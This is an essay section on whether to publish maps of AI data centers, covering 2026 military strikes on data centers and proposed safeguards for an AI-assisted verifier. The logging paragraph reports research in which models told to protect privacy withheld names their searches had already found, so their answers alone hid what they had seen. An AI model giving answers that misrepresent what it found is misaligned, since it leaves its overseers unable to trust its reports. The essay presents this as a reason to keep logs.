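### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Armed forces attacked data centers several times in 2026. Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. More than six months later, one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that customers also lost data permanently.

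In September, Russian attacks on data centers in Ukraine disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). In October, Ukrainian drones reportedly hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company:

- **Sasovo** shut down, and Yandex's network connectivity fell to around 70 percent of normal, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*.
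- **Kaluga**, a 63 MW site, is the largest data center in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the attack as part of a series apparently aimed at Russia's AI development.
- **Vladimir** was the third site, as DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports.

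It isn't clear whether published locations helped any of these attackers. A military that can fly drones hundreds of kilometers into another country usually has its own intelligence on what is there, and Yandex has only five data centers in Russia. Such an attacker may find current information about a site's condition more useful than its address. If a public database showed that a damaged site was running again, the attacker would know when to strike again.

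Thieves and saboteurs have fewer resources, so a detailed map could help them more. In December 2022, gunfire at two electrical substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers. A map that shows which substation supplies a data center, and how little backup power the data center has, would show a similar attacker where it is most vulnerable. Thieves would be more interested in when the chips arrive, since a single H100 has sold for about $28,000. Spies would probably find the names of staff with access to the building most valuable.

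### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open maps argue that secrecy about large sites protects very little. A gigawatt campus is almost impossible to hide, so foreign militaries can find it without a nonprofit's website. Secrecy mostly withholds information from the neighbors, who breathe the exhaust and share the water and power supply. In Memphis and Southaven, residents and their lawyers could challenge xAI's turbines only because they had photographs and public records.

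This argument is convincing for a large site's location, size, power supply, water use and emissions. It is much weaker for the names of the night staff or the layout of the electrical connections, which residents rarely need in order to object to a project. It also doesn't justify an equally detailed map of small sites. A neighbor may know that a warehouse down the road contains servers, but a searchable list of all such warehouses gives strangers information they didn't have.

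### Safeguards and what they cost

A verifier can limit these harms with a few rules, though most of them will cause it to miss something.

A minimum site size of 10 MW would keep most hospitals, shops and homes out of the search. It would barely affect a database like Epoch AI's, whose 96 sites average 157 MW of IT power. But the verifier would miss a developer who split a training run among 6 MW sites. The verifier should review the minimum every year as chips become more efficient, and leave searches for smaller sites to inspectors with legal powers.

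The verifier could use only a fixed list of sources, which could include permits, deeds, company registers, securities filings, satellite images and company announcements. The list would exclude workers' personal online accounts, phone locations and household electricity data. The verifier would therefore lose some clues about which chips a site uses and who its tenants are, the facts that are hardest to find in official records. For example, an engineer's profile might mention installing a certain type of chip at a site that no permit connects to an AI company. The verifier could still accept information from workers who choose to come forward.

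The agent can replace each personal name with a role and a code, such as "permit contact 14". If the same person signed for two shell companies, both records would have the same code, so the agent could still connect them. Someone outside the search team should hold the list that matches codes to names. Replacing names makes detection only slightly harder, except when two records spell a name differently and software gives them separate codes, because the agent could then miss the connection.

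Wen and Li's results show that masking names isn't enough, so the agent should also delete job histories and other personal details unrelated to the site. But the provenance record links to the original document, where the names are still visible. A verifier can publish the permit number instead of a copy of the file, so that readers could still check the claim, though with more effort.

**Logging queries and results.** The log should include every page the agent retrieved and every answer it gave. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, 37 percent of the responses that withheld a name came from searches that had already found it. Someone who read only the answers would have missed this. Logging barely reduces what the verifier can detect, but the log is sensitive because it shows which people the agent came across and which sites the verifier suspects. Only a few people should have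 access to it, and the verifier should delete the personal details after a set time.

**Delayed or less precise publication.** A delay gives an operator time to fix a security problem and makes the data less useful to an attacker. It also makes the totals out of date. If compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, a total published three months late is about 21 percent too low. Delay can do more harm to enforcement. With a six-month delay, the October 31, 2025, photographs of 18 turbines at Southaven would have come out at the end of April 2026, after the state had approved a permit and the NAACP had sued.

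Publishing only a site's nearest town does little to hide a gigawatt campus, because anyone could then find it in a free satellite image. It works better for a 15 MW site in a city, but outsiders could not then check the estimate. A reasonable compromise is to publish the exact location and capacity of large sites promptly, but leave out electrical layouts, delivery dates and staff details. In a war zone, the verifier should also withhold whether a site is running.

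An independent reviewer should approve any search that focuses on a person and check a random sample of the rest. A clean sample can't rule out rare misuse, and a single search can be enough to expose a protester. Software should therefore flag every search that contains a person's name, even though this will also flag searches for companies named after their founders.

An operator could remove evidence before a review committee meets, so the verifier should be free to order a satellite image of a site at once. It should need approval only before looking into the people who work or live there.
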